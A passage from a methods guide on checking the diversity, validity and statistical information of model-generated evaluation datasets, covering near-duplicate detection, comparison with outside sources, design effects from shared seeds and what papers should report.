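The researcher should send each prompt at least 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and measure how much the responses to each prompt vary before pooling them. Different prompts can also lead the model to the same default. For example, a prompt about fever and one about headaches might both keep producing a worried mother who writes late at night.

The number of items per request also affects diversity. When Singh and colleagues asked for medical questions and answers one at a time, diversity almost disappeared in every model they tested this way. Asking for as many as possible in each reply worked best, but between 6% and 19% of the prompts in the resulting datasets were still exact repeats. The researchers work for Adaption, which sells a competing data generator, so their comparison with their own product needs independent confirmation, but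 the repeat figures are easier to trust because anyone can count the repeats.

Rewording a request also tests whether a result depends on one phrasing. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's safe response to one version of a request does not show that it will respond safely to other versions. The researcher should record which items are rewordings of the same request, because they are not independent evidence.

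### Removing invalid items and finding near-duplicates

Invalid items can make a dataset look more varied, so researchers need to remove them before measuring diversity. Wang and colleagues showed this after removing most examples of certain attractions from a set of travel conversations. Replacing keywords in the remaining conversations raised the diversity score from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.00 to 0.82. In one example, a request for sporting attractions was followed by a question about whether the user preferred museums or concerts. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini instead gave a diversity score of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99.

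Validity checks should cover the answer key as well as the wording. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses outside sources to make sure its safety tests have correct labels, and it treats novelty and diversity as separate goals. Recording the attributes of rejected items also helps. If a filter removes most of the badly spelled messages, the remaining set will no longer represent people who write that way.

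A check for exact matches misses questions that are almost identical. *FUSE* (2026) measures the similarity of two questions by dividing the number of eight-character runs they share by the number that occur in either. In a bank of 200 questions about potentially dangerous knowledge, no two were identical, but 38 were redundant at a similarity threshold of 0.80, which left 162 distinct questions. Confidence intervals calculated as if all 200 were independent would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}$, or 1.11.

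Comparing text character by character misses paraphrases, so the researcher should also compare embeddings and read pairs above and below the proposed similarity threshold. A comparison dataset helps in choosing the threshold, because items on one subject naturally resemble each other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) used a set of school mathematics problems as its baseline and found that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a safety benchmark, were nearly identical to others.

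*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that near-duplicates inflate apparent coverage, and it adds a new scenario only if it differs enough from the existing ones. This filter suits a test meant to cover many situations, but it would distort a dataset meant to mirror real patient messages, because many patients ask the same thing. Before deleting near-duplicates from such a dataset, the researcher should compare their rate with the rate in real messages.

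### Comparing the set with an outside source

The next check is to label each item by attribute and compare each category's share with its share in records, a survey or real examples. Suppose a clinic's records show that 40% of messages concern medicines, 35% symptoms and 25% appointments, while the shares in the generated messages are 70%, 25% and 5%. The total variation distance is half of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.30, so 30% of the generated messages would have to change category to match the records. The researcher should also check combinations of attributes, because the shares for age and subject could each match the records even if every older patient in the generated set asked about medicines.

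High diversity scores cannot replace this comparison. Wang and colleagues removed random words from real requests and had a model fill the gaps. The more words they removed, the more varied the requests became and the less they resembled the real ones.

A dataset can also cover everything on its own list of attributes and still omit something important. Yadav's generator extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three kinds of scenario for each, which filled all 90 places in its plan. None of the 90 scenarios tested the rule on cancelling within 24 hours, so the set could not directly detect the deletion of that rule. The generating model had drawn up the list itself. A person could have found the gap by comparing the list with the policy before running any tests.

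If real examples are available, rewriting them can work better than generating items from scratch. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that model-generated conversations written from scratch formed several dense clusters, while real conversations and rewritten versions of them did not.

### A second metric, a second model and a random sample

One metric may miss a difference that another detects. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), several models' outputs had almost the same diversity of meaning, but the Llama models' wording was more repetitive. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* applied two embedding measures of diversity to its regenerated questions. One was 2.9% higher on average than for the original model-written set and the other was 1% lower, so there was little basis for calling the new set more or less diverse.

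For test questions, the second metric can use models' results instead of the questions' text. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) counts two questions as redundant if they rank models the same way, even if their wording differs. Comparing results and comparing text each find overlaps that the other misses.

Researchers can test whether a finding depends on one model's defaults by generating data with a second model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write scenarios in four subject areas and GPT-5.4 in three others. The tested models showed the same patterns of behaviour in all seven areas. A stronger check would have both generators write scenarios for every area, because differences between subjects could otherwise hide differences between generators. Even then, agreement could reflect defaults that both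 generators share.

The scoring method can also affect the result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applies each of five benchmarks' scoring methods to the prompts of all five, which separates the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring method.

Finally, the researcher should read a random sample, not the first items or the highest-rated ones. If a fault affects 5% of the items, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reading every item from a few randomly chosen prompts side by side also helps, since repetition is easy to miss when other material comes in between. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated the realism of each test scenario. Such ratings are useful evidence that the scenarios are valid, but they don't measure how much the scenarios differ from one another.

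### How much information the dataset contains

Consider a constructed example in which a researcher writes 40 seeds, such as "a parent asks about a child's fever", and has a model turn each into 25 scenarios. The researcher then records whether a chatbot passes each of the 1,000 scenarios. Scenarios from the same seed tend to have the same result, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3, while different seeds are independent. With $m$ scenarios per seed, the variance of the average is larger than for independent scenarios by a factor called the design effect:

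$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 24 \times 0.3 = 8.2 .$$

The 1 is each result's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the 24 other results from the same seed. The dataset therefore contains as much information about the pass rate as about 122 independent scenarios (1,000/8.2). If the chatbot passes half of the scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 if all 1,000 were independent.

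The table shows what happens with other numbers of seeds and scenarios at the same correlation.

| Seeds | Scenarios per seed | Total | Equivalent independent scenarios | Margin around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 10 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 | 9 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 130 | 9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 5 points |

Generating more scenarios from the same 40 seeds barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent scenarios cannot exceed 40/0.3, or 133. Spreading 1,000 scenarios over 200 seeds is far more informative.

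A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a mathematics test of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the repeated problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The same adjustment multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for a reading test with many questions per passage, but by only 1.10 for another. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from their own results. The correlation can also differ between models, because it measures how similarly a model performs on related items, not how similar the items look.

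To be cautious, researchers can average the results from each seed and treat each average as one observation. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people who disclose mental health problems, reworded each questionnaire item five times, combined the results into 42 symptom groups, and based its statistical tests on those 42 observations.

Whether to adjust for seeds depends on how the researcher chose them. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for grouped data in general. The adjustment is necessary if the 40 seeds stand for a much larger population of situations, but not if the claim is about those 40 situations alone.

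Even the wider margin may be too narrow, because it is based on only 40 seeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable for small tests, including those with grouped questions. The margin also covers only chance variation. If a model wrote the seeds and never produced one about a patient who can't afford treatment, no statistical adjustment would reveal the omission.

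### What to report

A paper that uses generated data should give readers enough detail to judge its variety:

- the intended population and the outside source for its attribute shares;
- the generating models and dates, the full prompts, the sampling settings and the number of items per request;
- the number of seeds and the number of items from each;
- how many items the researchers removed as invalid or duplicate, and by what rules;
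- at least two diversity measures, within each prompt and for the whole set, with the same measures for a reference sample of equal size;
- attribute shares beside those of the outside source, including any combinations with no items;
- results for each important attribute, with margins of error that account for shared seeds.

An overall average can hide a serious failure. When Yadav removed the airline agent's tool for cancelling reservations, the pass rate on the 90 generated scenarios fell by 8 percentage points, too little to count as a detection under the study's rules. The pass rate fell by 67 points on the 12 scenarios that involved the tool.

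Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. In the constructed example, the result would read "The chatbot passed 50% of 1,000 scenarios (40 seeds with 25 scenarios each; 95% margin of error 9 percentage points, adjusted for seeds)."
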